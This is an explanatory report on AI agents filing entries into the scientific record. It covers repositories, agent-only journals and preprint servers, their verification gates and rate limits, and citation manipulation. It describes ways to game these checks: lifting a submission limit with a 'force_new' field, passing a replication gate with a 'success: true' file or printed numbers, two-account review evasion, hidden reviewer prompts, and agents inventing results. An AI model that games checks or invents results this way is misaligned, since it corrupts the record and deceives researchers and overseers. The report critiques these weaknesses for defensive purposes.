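# AI agents writing into the scientific record: integrity risks, verification and rate limits

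## What is the scientific record, and how can an AI agent write to it?

The scientific record is the lasting, citable body of papers, data, reviews and corrections, along with the metadata that links them. Metadata is the machine-readable details of each work, such as its authors, dates, identifiers and reference list. Journals, preprint servers, repositories and indexes maintain the record, and nearly all of these systems were built for human authors. AI agents now write to them too. An agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out steps with tools, without anyone approving each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it. An entry is anything filed in the record, including a paper, a citation, a review or a report on someone else's result.

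### An agent files a report

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face and the research site alphaXiv opened a 19-day contest to re-test the papers accepted at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The contestants used coding agents, and Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a guide written for the agent rather than its operator. The agent reads a paper, picks out the main claims, and runs a script that sets up a "logbook", a small website with one page per claim. It then runs its experiments through a tool that records the exact command, the output and the duration, and writes down its findings, such as the guide's example of a score of 0.841 against the paper's 0.843. Finally it attaches its code and data, checks the logbook against a template with another script, and publishes with one command. The command won't publish a logbook that fails the check unless the agent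 adds an override.

Nobody has to read anything up to that point. An automated judge then gives each claim a verdict. Hugging Face awarded two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification and one point for a small-scale test, and the organisers verified the prize winners' results themselves. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

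This case includes most parts of the record: a peer-reviewed paper with an identifier, a report on it, a log of what the agent ran, a verdict, and an account name that stands for whoever is responsible. The logbook has no DOI, the lasting identifier that makes a work easy to cite and index, because the guide does not require one. It has only a web address on one company's site. To make its report citable in the way a paper is, an agent would deposit the same files in a repository.

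### Who may write, and who checks

Bast, Cabanac and colleagues, in *Open Scholarly Information Systems*, report on a September 2025 seminar for people who run this infrastructure. They sort the open systems into repositories, authorities that issue identifiers, and aggregators that collect metadata from the other two. Journals are a separate layer with the heaviest checks. Anyone may submit, but an editor and usually a few reviewers read a paper before the journal publishes it. Most publishers forbid naming an AI system as an author. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), a paper on agents that ran studies with human participants, notes that this makes fully autonomous work ineligible for standard peer review, because an identifiable person must answer for every submission.

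A preprint server posts papers without waiting for peer review. On arXiv, which serves physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields, volunteer moderators check each submission's topic and scholarly form before it goes public, but they do not referee it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the number two years earlier, and announced tighter limits on how often each author may submit.

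Open repositories take almost any kind of research output. Zenodo, which the physics laboratory CERN operates, accepts deposits from any registered user through a web form or a programming interface. Its policy page *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* allows AI as a tool but requires that every deposit rest on research its authors did, and *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* rules out fake journals and false claims of peer review. *How does Zenodo deal with spam?* explains that Zenodo uses both software and staff against spam, but that its moderators are not subject experts and cannot judge scientific quality. If an account is flagged for manual review, the name and affiliation in the user's profile help staff decide whether a real person is behind it, according to *What can I do to avoid spam detection?*. Review is stricter in the EU Open Research Repository,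 a part of Zenodo. Under its *Curation policy*, Zenodo staff review direct submissions and each project's community reviews its own.

Authors rarely deal with the DOI agencies. Publishers mostly use Crossref and repositories mostly use DataCite. They join as members and send in metadata, which the agency registers. A DOI is therefore weak evidence of anything except registration. *The Collaborative Exoskeleton of AI Science* (2026), an essay on AI and scholarly infrastructure, mentions DOIs that lead to a South Park film and to a fake article on an alien detector. ORCID provides a similar identifier for people, which researchers create themselves and link to their papers.

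Citation indexes such as Google Scholar, OpenAlex, Dimensions and Semantic Scholar mostly work without submissions. Their software gathers metadata or crawls the web, then counts the citations it finds.

### From a deposit to a citation count

Zenodo documents every request a program can send it. The first four steps below come from its developer guide, *REST API*.

1. The operator registers an account and creates an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The token identifies the account. It gives no sign of whether a person or a program is using it.
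2. The agent opens an empty deposit and uploads a file.
3. The agent sends the metadata. Zenodo requires a type, a publication date, a title, a description and at least one author's name. Affiliation and ORCID identifier are optional. Software checks the format, so it rejects an empty name field, but an invented name fits the format as well as a real one. The depositor can also fill in a reference list and links of the type "cites".
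4. The agent sends a publish request, and Zenodo registers a DOI with DataCite. The guide describes no human approval at this step. A person may look if the spam controls flag the record.
5. Indexes pick the record up. OpenAlex takes in works from DataCite, while Google Scholar's crawler can do without a DOI and looks for public PDFs that have the form of a paper. Software does all of this.
6. Somebody cites the record in a new paper. If that paper goes to a journal, an editor and reviewers read it. This is the most thorough human look in the whole chain, and it falls on the citing paper, not on the deposit.
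7. The journal's publisher sends the new paper's reference list to Crossref, and services such as Dimensions and OpenAlex use that list in their counts. Again only software is at work.

The last step is less reliable than it looks, because the reference list a publisher registers may not match the one in the paper. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, found at least 80,205 references in the Crossref records of a single journal that did not appear in its articles, all pointing to papers in that same journal. One article gained 6,059 citations this way. It had about 1,700 citations in Dimensions and 1,800 in OpenAlex, so much of the padding may have stayed out of those counts, but some did get in.

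False deposits can get partway along this path. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found 1,655 Zenodo records attributed to two journals that do not exist. The depositors had entered publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite's servers record their own registration dates, which depositors cannot edit, and 99% of these fell in March or April 2026. All 1,655 records had working DOIs. By May 2026, however, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of them, and they had not appeared in the "cited by" lists of the real papers they cited. The forgers had therefore completed the fourth step but, at least in that index, had not reached the fifth.

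### Citations, attestations and replication reports

An author who cites a work is claiming that it exists and is relevant to their own. Anyone can check both claims by following up the reference. Someone who looks only at the citation count has to trust that each counted reference appears in a paper and that the paper's author had a scholarly reason for including it.

An attestation is a statement, often with a digital signature, that someone did or found something, such as "I ran this code and got this number". The captured commands and outputs in an ICML logbook are close to this. The reader has to trust that the run happened as described and that whoever vouches for it was in a position to know. Signing takes little effort, and a person can sign for an agent's work without having examined it. *Closing the empirical loop* says that, for authorship, publishers will increasingly have to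 distinguish meaningful human accountability from "superficial human attestation".

A replication report describes an attempt to obtain a published result again. It usually contains attestations, along with a judgement that the attempt was a fair test of the original claim. That judgement can be wrong even when every number is right. In a forum thread started by ProCreations, who said they had come second in the ICML contest, an unsigned commenter compared two logbooks on the same mathematical corollary. One agent tested the endpoint of the corollary's range, where a parameter equals 2/3, and reported the corollary false. The other tested smaller values, found a mismatch at 0.66, attributed it to slow convergence and reported the corollary true. The automated judge accepted both reports because each matched the evidence in its own logbook. The commenter counted 405 claims with opposite verdicts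 like these, across 240 papers. The tally is anonymous and deserves some caution, but Abid gives nearly the same number of papers with conflicting results, 242.

Replication reports also come in two forms that people often confuse. Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether the published numbers come out. Replication in the strict sense means collecting new data to see whether the finding holds. A reproduction can expose a coding error or a misreported figure, but it can't show that the finding was a fluke, because it uses the same data. A strict replication can, but it is harder to interpret when it fails, because the new sample may differ from the old one in some way that matters.

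Work on agents covers both reproduction and replication. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) cite recent studies in which agents run the code supplied with a social science paper, then ask whether an agent can rewrite the analysis from the methods section without that code. This is a more demanding kind of reproduction because it also tests whether the paper describes its method properly. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a set of test cases from the social and behavioural sciences, covers strict replication, in which the agent must decide whether a new sample meets criteria that researchers fixed in advance. The ICML contest used "reproduction" loosely. Contestants could replace a paper's language model with a comparable open one and still earn a full verdict, provided the model was not the paper's contribution. An experiment with a different model generates new data, so it is closer to replication.

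### Three routes for an agent

What separates the routes is the name on the entry.

On a platform built for agents, the entry carries the agent's own name, so readers know that an agent wrote it. *For Agents*, from the Agentic Journal of Political Science, describes the interface for one such platform, a journal where agents write and review the papers. To submit a replication, an agent sends its token, the text, the exact model it ran on and, optionally, the DOI of the study it re-tested. The journal listed three replications from one agent, "comradeS", dated 3 to 6 June 2026.

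An agent can also use an ordinary platform under a real person's name, with little more than that person's token. For example, wentorai's *zenodo api*, a text file for agents to load, includes the requests that fill in Zenodo's metadata and publish the record. This may be harmless if the person did the research and checked the deposit, but the entry looks exactly the same if they did neither, so use of this route is very hard to measure. Boboris attributes part of arXiv's growth to AI tools, but a person may still have submitted a paper written with AI help, so the submission figures are at best an indirect sign of how much agents submit.

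Papers can also appear under the name of an invented author. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) created an author called Rachel So (an anagram of "e-scholar") and used AI to generate more than ten papers under that name. Each paper stated that Rachel So was an AI scientist. Journals and preprint servers would not have allowed such an author, so the researchers put the papers on a plain web server and set up a Google Scholar profile. The first paper appeared in March 2025. In August, *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript, an invitation the researchers declined, and a bachelor's thesis cited one of the papers. The profile did not mention AI, and the researchers think the student probably did not know that Rachel So was one. This is a single case with one documented citation, so it shows little more than that this route is possible.

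The Zenodo records took the same route, but without any disclosure. Their most frequent author, with 77 papers, was "Elena Vasquez", a name that Anthropic's Claude models tend to give to fictional scientists. Brzozowski and Chung call named authors who do not exist "ghosts". The pace of roughly 25 records a day for two months suggests automation, but not necessarily a full agent, since a simple script connected to a language model could have done the same. Real names can also appear alongside invented ones. On the networking site ResearchGate, Brzozowski and Chung found a profile, verified through a university email address, with 35 papers in unconnected fields and several ghosts among the co-authors.

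### Error, negligence and fraud

When an entry turns out to be false, whether anyone is at fault depends on what the operator knew and checked, not on whose name is on the entry.

An error is a mistake made despite reasonable care. Abid acknowledges that some of the falsifications ICML contestants reported were wrong, which people discovered by reviewing them. The remedy is to correct the record with a visible link from the false report to the better one, without a penalty that would discourage people from filing honest attempts.

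Negligence means skipping an easy and obvious check. Language models invent references, and a lookup in Crossref will often show that a cited paper does not exist. *The Collaborative Exoskeleton of AI Science* cites an investigation by the detection company GPTZero, which found that about 2% of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, another leading AI conference, contained at least one fabricated reference. The reviewers had missed them all. Platforms can deal with much of this negligence by running the lookup on each new entry and holding the operator responsible for what it would have caught.

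Fraud requires intent to deceive, and the backdated Zenodo records are a very clear example. Better lookups would do little to stop them, because ghost-authored papers can cite real work and these had real DOIs. Whoever made them could also adapt to any check on format. The useful measures are removing the records, tracing the account to a person, and making new accounts hard to obtain. It also matters to find the right culprit. In the case of the article with 6,059 extra references, Besançon and colleagues saw no reason to think its authors had anything to do with them.

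AI agents make negligence harder to distinguish from fraud, because an agent can make up a result that its operator never asked for. If a careless operator submits that result without reading it, the entry could be identical to one from an operator who wanted a made-up result. A platform that sees only one such entry can rarely tell whether it came from carelessness or fraud. In the Zenodo case, the evidence of intent came from the pattern of more than 1,600 records with the same two fictitious journals and the same kind of false date.

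## Which platforms invite agents to write, and what do they check?

Unlike Zenodo, a platform built for agents can require a record of every run before it accepts an entry, which helps distinguish carelessness from fraud. Some of the platforms below do require this, at least nominally. Others accept the agent's claim that the run took place, and some check little more than the format of the request.

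### Where these platforms came from

The forerunner of these platforms, *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, March 2025), let groups of AI agents upload research reports to a shared server and read one another's. The agents looked for better ways to prompt a language model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. Agents that could consult their own earlier reports raised accuracy by 11.4% relative to the baseline, and several groups sharing the server raised it by 13.7%. A false report could do little damage because the test scores soon showed whether an idea worked. Most research has no answer key, so later platforms have needed other ways to check reports.

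Several platforms from 2026 borrow from Moltbook, a social network where only agents may post. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), Moltbook launched on 28 January 2026 and had 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. One person can register many agents, so this is a poor measure of how many people took part. New platforms are still appearing. The Chinese news report *刚刚，alphaXiv甩出AI Agent专属预印本服务器* (机器之心, 20 November 2026) describes how alphaXiv, one of the organisers of the ICML contest, has set up a preprint server where agents from different labs propose hypotheses, design experiments and exchange results.

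Platform builders most often justify inviting agents by the volume of papers that AI can produce. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AiraXiv*, mention a research system that can produce more than 100 papers in about ten days, and human reviewers could not keep up if many people ran one. They also want to publish negative results and reproducibility studies, which journals tend to neglect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *aiXiv*, add that the usual bans on AI authors leave agents with nowhere to publish good work. Guowei Huang, one of aiXiv's creators, defends accepting such work on principle, saying in *A new preprint server welcomes papers written and reviewed by AI* (2025) that "AI-generated knowledge shouldn't be treated differently."

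The volume of submissions is a good reason to want faster review, but it isn't evidence that review without people is accurate enough. Its accuracy depends on what each platform checks.

### One submission to a political science journal

The Agentic Journal of Political Science documents its process in more detail than the other platforms do. It is still in alpha, and even its editor is an agent.

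The operator signs up with an email address and pastes back a code. If the site is running in development mode without an email provider, the code appears in the operator's terminal, so the address doesn't have to work. The operator then registers an agent by giving a name, some topics and a model, and receives a token for it. One more command registers another agent. The sign-up page, which uses the slightly different name Agent Journal of Political Science, states that agent identity is self-declared. It describes the $1 submission fee as "friction, not revenue", and the journal has waived the fee during the alpha.

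The Agentic Journal of Political Science requires agents to submit the paper's text, an anonymized copy, the model name, a title, an abstract of at most 150 words, the type of paper, its topics and a word count. According to its *Submission guideline*, the journal accepts the model name without checking it and treats a false one as a matter of reputation.

An editor agent picks up new papers twice a day. The Agentic Journal of Political Science's *Review process* lists four automated checks that come before any outside review:

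- A second agent reads the paper for coherence, method and novelty.
- The editor reruns the paper's code in a sealed environment and compares the output with the numbers in the text.
- Software looks up every citation in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. One that it can't find earns a warning, and two or more mean rejection.
- Software checks the format, including whether the anonymous copy is really anonymous.

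The citation lookup catches references to nonexistent works, which NeurIPS reviewers missed and which the journal calls the most common reason for rejecting AI-written manuscripts. The lookup can only confirm that a cited work exists, so an agent can still cite a real paper for a finding that isn't in it.

The editor agent then matches each original research paper by topic with two reviewer agents. Within three days, each must score the paper, name its weakest claim and describe evidence that would prove that claim false, which is more than many human review forms require. If too few outside agents are available, the journal uses reviewers run by its own operator, and if no reviewer submits a review, the editor agent writes one. The journal marks both cases in the public record, so readers can see when a paper completed review without an outside reviewer. It publishes both accepted and rejected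 papers with their reviews, but papers that fail the first four checks stay private.

No agent may review a paper by an agent with the same owner, which the editor enforces by comparing account numbers. Opening an account takes little more than an email address, so someone can evade the rule by registering two agents on separate accounts (a simple Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many).

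The closest thing to a rate limit is the Agentic Journal of Political Science's rule against submitting a second paper while the first is under consideration. According to the journal's documentation, the rule exists to catch revisions sent to the wrong place. An agent can override it by adding a "force_new" field to its request. The 20 newest papers on the journal's list are all replications by comradeS, and ten of them were with the editor at the same time. ComradeS presumably either used that field or belongs to a site administrator, since administrators are exempt from the rule.

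The same list raises doubts about how active the journal still is. The newest paper dates from 6 June 2026. The oldest of the ten waiting papers dates from 22 May, so it had waited at least 15 days in a process that is supposed to take four or five.

### The replication gate

The editor agent assesses replications without outside reviewers, on the grounds that the work is mostly mechanical. The rule against reviewing for the same owner therefore never applied to the journal's 20 newest papers.

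The Agentic Journal of Political Science applies an extra check to replications at the decision stage. The editor automatically rejects a replication, whatever any reviewer recommended, unless it meets one of two documented conditions. The paper can mention approved software, which the editor detects by searching the text for a few fixed patterns, such as a reference to the public code repository of the journal's reference agent. Alternatively, the paper's folder can contain a file with the line "success: true".

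Both routes depend on what the author's side declares. An agent can mention software it never ran, and the operator or the agent's own software usually adds the success file to the public repository after submission.

The larger problem is that the journal would reject some honest reports of failed replications. If an agent uses its own software and finds that a published result does not hold, it can't truthfully mention the approved software. It also can't truthfully write "success: true", because the journal defines the file as a statement that the replication reproduced the original results. An agent that invented a successful run could pass by adding one line.

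Suppose that 100 agents outside the approved software each test a different paper, honestly and competently, and 40 find that the result fails. The gate lets through the 60 successes and stops the 40 failures. Anyone who looked only at accepted papers would see a success rate of 100%, when the true rate was 60%. The gate therefore builds in publication bias, which replication is supposed to correct.

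A yes-or-no field also fits many replications badly. The title of one waiting paper by comradeS begins "Exact Numbers, Fragile Inference". An agent that gets the same numbers but doubts the conclusion has no obviously correct value to enter.

The earlier rerun of the code reduces the damage somewhat. It should catch an agent that reports numbers its code never produced, which is probably the most common kind of sloppiness. But the editor compares the output with the replication's own text, so a script that only prints the desired numbers would pass. An honest report of a failed replication would also pass, since its code and text agree, but the gate would then stop it. It is also unclear how the rerun works in practice. The Agentic Journal of Political Science guideline requires authors to send an archive of code and data with the submission, but the documented request has no field for one,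 only an optional field for a link.

A better submission check would require the log of the run and record success or failure as a finding. The journal already has a partial check. When the Institute for Replication, whose replications are done by people, has tested the same paper, an agent can submit a side-by-side comparison that includes what only the agent or only the humans found. This gives readers some outside evidence of the quality of the agent's report.

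### How SOTAVerified reaches 25 points

SOTAVerified, a registry of machine learning results, gives each paper a score instead of a pass or fail. Its builder, uberdavid, introduces himself in *SOTAVerified the open verification layer for ML research* as David, a machine learning researcher at Meta working on this independently. He started it after the closure of Papers with Code, which linked papers to their code and benchmark results. SOTAVerified took over that data and now lists 658,000 papers, 257,000 code links and 59,000 benchmark results.

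Anyone can submit a reproduction with hardware details and a log of the run, and the paper's score updates immediately. Agents may file these logs, and a single logged-in user can promote one. A log is better evidence than the journal's success file because readers can inspect it and sometimes spot an impossible one. David has filed reproductions of two papers, with logs from runs on his own graphics card.

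The score is weaker than the logs beneath it. A code repository is worth 5 points, a claim by the paper's author 10, and a reproduction 10. If *r* and *a* are 1 when a paper has a repository and an author claim, and 0 when it doesn't, and *n* is the number of reproductions, the score is

5*r* + 10*a* + 10*n*.

SOTAVerified's page describes 25 points as a sign of two independent reproductions. A repository earns 5 points and each reproduction earns 10, so a repository and two reproductions do total 25. But an author's claim also earns 10 points, so a repository, a claim and only one reproduction can reach the same total without anyone cheating, even though the author has the most to gain from a high score.

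David wants research agents to query the registry before they spend computing time on a result. An agent that reads only the number can't distinguish the two cases, so it may build on a paper that one person has rerun once. Showing a separate count of reproductions that excludes the author's claim would fix this, but it wouldn't show whether two accounts belong to two people.

### Preprint servers with AI reviewers

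On aiXiv, AI reviewers decide what gets published. Agents submit proposals or papers through an API, and software first scans each PDF for hidden instructions to the reviewers, such as a request in white text for a positive review. Five language models then vote, and a submission is accepted if at least three vote for it. According to Zhang and colleagues, papers are held to roughly the standard of a workshop, which is lower than that of a main conference. Accepted papers receive a DOI, so they can reach citation indexes the same way as a Zenodo deposit. In August 2025 the project offered only a waiting list, but by December news coverage described the platform as open.

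The five-model vote gives less protection if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly accept a certain bad paper one time in five. If their errors were independent, three or more would accept it about 6% of the time. If they always erred together, they would accept it 20% of the time, the same as a single model. Authors may also revise and resubmit, so a bad paper gets several chances.

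AiraXiv treats AI reviews as advice. An agent can post a paper, read the reviews, and upload a new version without human involvement, although automated screening may reject harmful material. The platform also handled submissions for a 2025 conference on AI scientists, where three AI systems reviewed each paper before a human expert made the final decision. Pan and colleagues report that the experts accepted 42 of the 114 submissions. The acceptance rate was 31.7% for the 82 AI-generated papers and 50% for the 32 human-written ones.

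These figures are among the few real results from any agent-facing platform. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the AI scores ranked the accepted paper higher 78% of the time. That makes the scores useful for sorting submissions, but a poor basis for deciding on their own. The true agreement between the scores and the experts may be lower, because experts who had read the AI reviews could have relied on them.

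On ClawReview, agents post papers and review one another's, and a paper counts as accepted once it has enough positive reviews from agents. People can only watch and highlight papers they like. The platform's builder mainly wants a public way to see what research agents can do, and reports almost no response from researchers so far.

GenRxiv accepts research that AI largely produced and publishes a plain-text guide for agents, so an agent can prepare the whole submission. The authors must be people with ORCID identifiers, and each must affirm that they have checked the work for accuracy. They don't have to disclose how they used AI. The site can't verify that the authors checked the work, but there is at least a named person to ask when a paper turns out to be false.

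### Social networks and bounties

Other platforms are designed more for debate among agents than for publishing papers. Chenhao Tan's lab at the University of Chicago built Agent4Science on the idea that science moves faster when researchers challenge one another, according to the university's Data Science Institute. People configure the agents and watch, but only the agents post.

To register, an agent sends a handle, a biography and a persona, including a "spice level" from 0 to 10 for how sharp its comments should be. The example request also contains an owner's claim token, which presumably links the agent to a person. A paper can list claims, methods, limitations and a link to code, but the documented request has no field for a run log.

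Agent4Science publishes rate limits. An agent may post one paper an hour, ten commentaries a day on other agents' papers, and one comment every ten seconds, up to 50 a day. It may also cast 60 votes a minute. Oddly, the paper limit allows 24 papers a day, more than twice the number of commentaries. The vote limit allows 86,400 votes a day, which is hardly a restriction, even though the site ranks papers by popularity.

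Agents publish papers, hypotheses and experiments on AgentArxiv, and others can claim a bounty for testing a result. ClawKit, a third-party directory of add-ons for agents, describes the bounties as reputation or platform rewards in a listing last updated on 1 May 2026. Bounties could encourage replication, which is hard work that usually earns little credit. The listing doesn't specify whether a failed replication earns as much as a successful one. If only success is rewarded, agents have the same reason to report it as they do at the political science journal.

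AgentArxiv's documented limit is 100 requests per 60 seconds. This protects the server from overload but does little to protect the scientific record. If filing a paper took a single request, an agent could file 144,000 a day without exceeding the limit.

ClawInstitute, from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, gives agents more than 1,000 scientific tools, so they can test claims as well as discuss them. In an early trial, agents proposed changes to a protein, received results from laboratory experiments people had already done, and used them to choose the next changes. This is a much better check than a vote because the agents' arguments couldn't change the results, but it only works where somebody already has the data.

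In *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for "AI Scientists" to Collaborate* (John, 2026), project lead Ada Fang warns that AI models tend to be very similar and very agreeable, and that they produce nothing useful when left to talk without direction. A vote among reviewers, like aiXiv's, is also least reliable when the reviewers are similar and agreeable.

On ClawdLab, another platform from early 2026, agents form labs and submit claims that outside software can test. The platform tries to avoid votes by giving the test results more weight than other agents' opinions. This works for a claim such as "this program sorts the list correctly", but helps much less with a claim that a survey measured what it was meant to measure.

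### How the platforms compare

The table gives the latest date available for each platform, but the platform may no longer be running. A dash means the value is unknown, not that there is none.

| Platform | Kinds of entry | Identity required | Limit | Human check | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Journal of Political Science (June 2026) | Papers, replications, reviews | Email address; agent describes itself | One paper at a time, but the agent can lift this | None as a rule | Publication; reputation scores planned |
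| SOTAVerified (2026) | Reproductions with logs | Login to promote a log | — | One logged-in user | Points on the paper's score |
| Agent4Science (undated) | Papers, commentaries, comments, votes | Handle and persona | 1 paper an hour; 10 commentaries and 50 comments a day | People configure agents and watch | Votes and followers |
| AgentArxiv (May 2026) | Papers, hypotheses, experiments, replications, reviews | Handle, biography, interests | 100 requests a minute | — | Bounties |
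| ClawInstitute (March 2026) | Ideas, experiments, critiques | — | — | People set the direction | — |
| ClawReview (2026) | Papers, reviews | — | — | People watch only | Acceptance by agents |
| aiXiv (December 2025) | Proposals, papers, reviews | — | — | Public comments | DOI |
| AiraXiv (May 2026) | Papers, comments | — | — | Final decision at its 2025 conference | Conference acceptance |
| GenRxiv (undated) | Papers | Human author with ORCID | — | Author commits to having checked | — |

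Only Agent4Science documents a firm cap on how many entries an agent may submit. Among the platforms whose identity rules are known, most apply them to an account or an agent, and only GenRxiv ties each paper to a person with an external identifier.

### Proposals that nobody has tested yet

Traxia (Dogah, 2026) is the most ambitious of the proposed systems. Dogah argues that AI agents could make research cheaper for people outside rich institutions, noting that sub-Saharan Africa had 14% of the world's population in 2018 but 0.7% of its researchers. Each paper would carry a list of claims with confidence ranges, a step-by-step trace of the reasoning, links to the earlier work it relies on, and the agent's digital signature. Dogah's paper states that it reports no empirical results. A prototype covers part of the format, the identity system and the scoring formula, but the peer review system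 is still in development.

The formula deserves a closer look, because readers would use its result to decide what to trust. Its default form is

score = 0.4*c* + 0.35*ρ* + 0.25*τ*.

Here *c* is the average confidence attached to the paper's claims. The replication score *ρ* is the share of replications that succeeded, with closer replications counting for more, and it starts at 0.5 before anyone has attempted one. *τ* is the share of claims with a complete reasoning trace.

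Confidence carries the most weight, and it is the easiest part for an author to inflate. If two papers both have a trace score of 0.5, a bold one with an average confidence of 0.9 that nobody has replicated gets 0.36 + 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.66. A cautious one with a confidence of 0.5 and a replication score of 0.9 gets 0.2 + 0.315 + 0.125 = 0.64, so it ranks lower despite a very good replication record.

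Dogah also claims that rankings stay the same when the weights move within a certain range, as long as the papers' three component scores differ by more than 0.05 in total. This pair is a counterexample, because its component scores differ by 0.8 in total and its ranking still changes. Weights of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25 are within the range, and they lower the bold paper's score to 0.62 and raise the cautious one's to 0.68. The choice of weights can therefore reverse a ranking, and nobody has yet tested the weights against real papers.

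Dogah recognises that agents may pad their reasoning traces to gain points, and it plans two defences. One is hostile reviewers who would look for empty steps, as part of a peer review system that is still unfinished. The other, which is only a proposal, would reduce the reputation of those who vouch for a paper if it proves unsound. Only the score that these defences are meant to protect already works in prototype.

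*ClawXiv* (2026) sets out a narrower plan for people who write papers with AI and lose work when a chat session breaks or an account changes. Its tools would turn their files into a signed bundle and then into a public preprint. They would check that the bundle is complete, the document builds, the signature is valid, and the content meets a minimum safety standard. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. The checks don't assess scientific quality, which remains the job of authors and readers, so a false paper can pass all of them.

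The Agentic Publication Protocol is also a specification without results. It would make the publication a version-controlled repository containing the paper, code, data, details of the computing environment and instructions for reproducing the results. A file written for agents would let a reader's own agent explain the work and try to reproduce its main findings. This would make checking easier, but the format alone can't ensure that anyone runs the code before the paper goes online.

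## How are citations manipulated, and what would catch it?

Citation fraud is much older than AI agents. A lot of it uses real papers, so it would pass a lookup like the one the Agentic Journal of Political Science runs.

### Why citations are worth faking

Universities consider citation counts when they hire and promote. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, emailed a survey to more than 30,000 people at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities. Only 574 replied, less than 2%, so the exact shares are uncertain. Most of the faculty who answered said they consider citations when they evaluate a candidate, and over 60% of those take the numbers from Google Scholar, more than from all other sources combined. University rankings and journal impact factors also depend on citations, so departments and publishers have a motive to inflate them too.

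Many evaluators use the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Someone whose four papers have 10, 8, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3. One more citation for the third paper and three more for the fourth would raise it to 4. A forger who targets the right papers can therefore raise an h-index with very few citations, at least early in a researcher's career.

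### Planted papers

The easiest method is to write a paper just to cite other papers, then post it where an index will find it. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012), in *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, did this by hand in less than half a day. They pasted together six documents under an invented author's name, each citing the same 129 papers by their own research group, and put them on a University of Granada web page. Google Scholar indexed the documents within a month and added all 774 citations. Torres-Salinas went from 227 citations to 409, though his h-index rose only from 9 to 11. The researchers deleted the documents on 17 May 2012, but the citations were still there 12 days later.

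Several co-authors asked about citations they had gained after Google Scholar alerted them. This safeguard takes little effort, but it only works when the person who benefits is honest.

In a similar test, Ibrahim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news by a fictional author at a fictional university, all citing only that author's work. arXiv blocked the author because new accounts need an email address from a research institution or an endorsement from another scientist. The preprint servers Authorea and OSF accepted the papers after two days, and ResearchGate accepted them immediately. Google Scholar then credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, enough to rank 36th on the site among researchers who list "Fake News" as an interest. It also created records for papers that existed only as entries in the other papers' reference lists, and counted the citations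 to them.

Anyone who can produce papers easily has an advantage in manipulating citations, because *n* papers that all cite one another yield *n*(*n* − 1) citations. Twenty papers can yield 380 citations, and 100 papers can yield 9,900.

Authorea removed the account and its papers after two weeks, but the citations stayed on Google Scholar, just as they had in 2012. Deleting a planted paper therefore hides the evidence while the cited author keeps the citations. Ibrahim and colleagues also examined five real authors with suspicious profiles and found that 32% of the articles citing them had disappeared from their original servers.

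Self-citation is fairly easy to spot, since all 380 citations came from the author's own papers. Citations from other people's papers are harder to spot, and they are for sale. The researchers paid a company $300 for 50 citations to their fictional author, which arrived within 40 days in five papers. Four of these papers discussed the politics of fake news but appeared in one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. Two of the five papers cited none of their listed references in the main text, and the other three left out between 69% and 90% of them.

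Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, tried the method on ResearchGate with one paper written by ChatGPT. The paper cited at least three others that they already suspected were AI-generated, and it carried two notices that AI had written it for an experiment. ResearchGate posted it anyway, and the suspect papers' citation counts rose within 24 hours. With one paper and no comparison group, they couldn't rule out other causes for the rise. The experiment gives clearer evidence that the site had no working check on content, since the labelled paper was still online when the researchers wrote up the experiment.

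### The citation concentration index

Ibrahim and colleagues found their five suspicious authors by filtering about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles. They looked first for a sudden jump in citations, which left 1,016 authors, and then for authors who had at least 18 of their works cited in a single paper, which left 114. In their peak year, the five suspicious authors had on average 96% fewer citations in Scopus, which selects the journals it covers, than in Google Scholar. For similar authors without the odd pattern, the gap was 43%.

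The researchers derived a citation concentration index, or c²-index, from these cases. A scientist's c²-index is the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite at least *n* of the scientist's works.

Suppose researcher A has 24 citations from eight papers, which list 6, 5, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 of A's works. Four papers list at least four works, but fewer than five list at least five, so A's index is 4. Those four papers supply 19 citations, or 79% of the total. Multiplying the index by this share gives an adjusted index of 4 × 0.79 = 3.2. Researcher B also has 24 citations, but each comes from a different paper. B's index is 1, the share is 100%, and the adjusted index is 1.

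The adjustment keeps scores low for famous scientists, whose works others often cite together. Some Nobel laureates have an index above 40, but none has an adjusted index above 2, because bulk citations are a small part of their total. In Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million papers, 485 scientists scored 5 or more. Four scientists known from public scandals over citations or publishing all scored above 5. Ibrahim and colleagues treat a high score as a warning sign, not proof, since a pioneer in a small field could earn one honestly.

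The index works because sellers pack many citations into few papers. Counted alone, the 50 purchased citations give an index of 5 when five papers contain ten each, but would give an index of 1 if spread over 50 papers. Each extra paper means more work or another fee for a human seller, but an agent can write one with little effort or expense, so the index will probably catch fewer cases as papers become easier to produce.

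The index is also hard for outsiders to compute. Google Scholar lists the citations a paper receives but not its references, so an outsider would need 45 separate searches to find that one paper cites 45 works by the same person. Google already has the data and could publish the index itself.

### References that exist only in metadata

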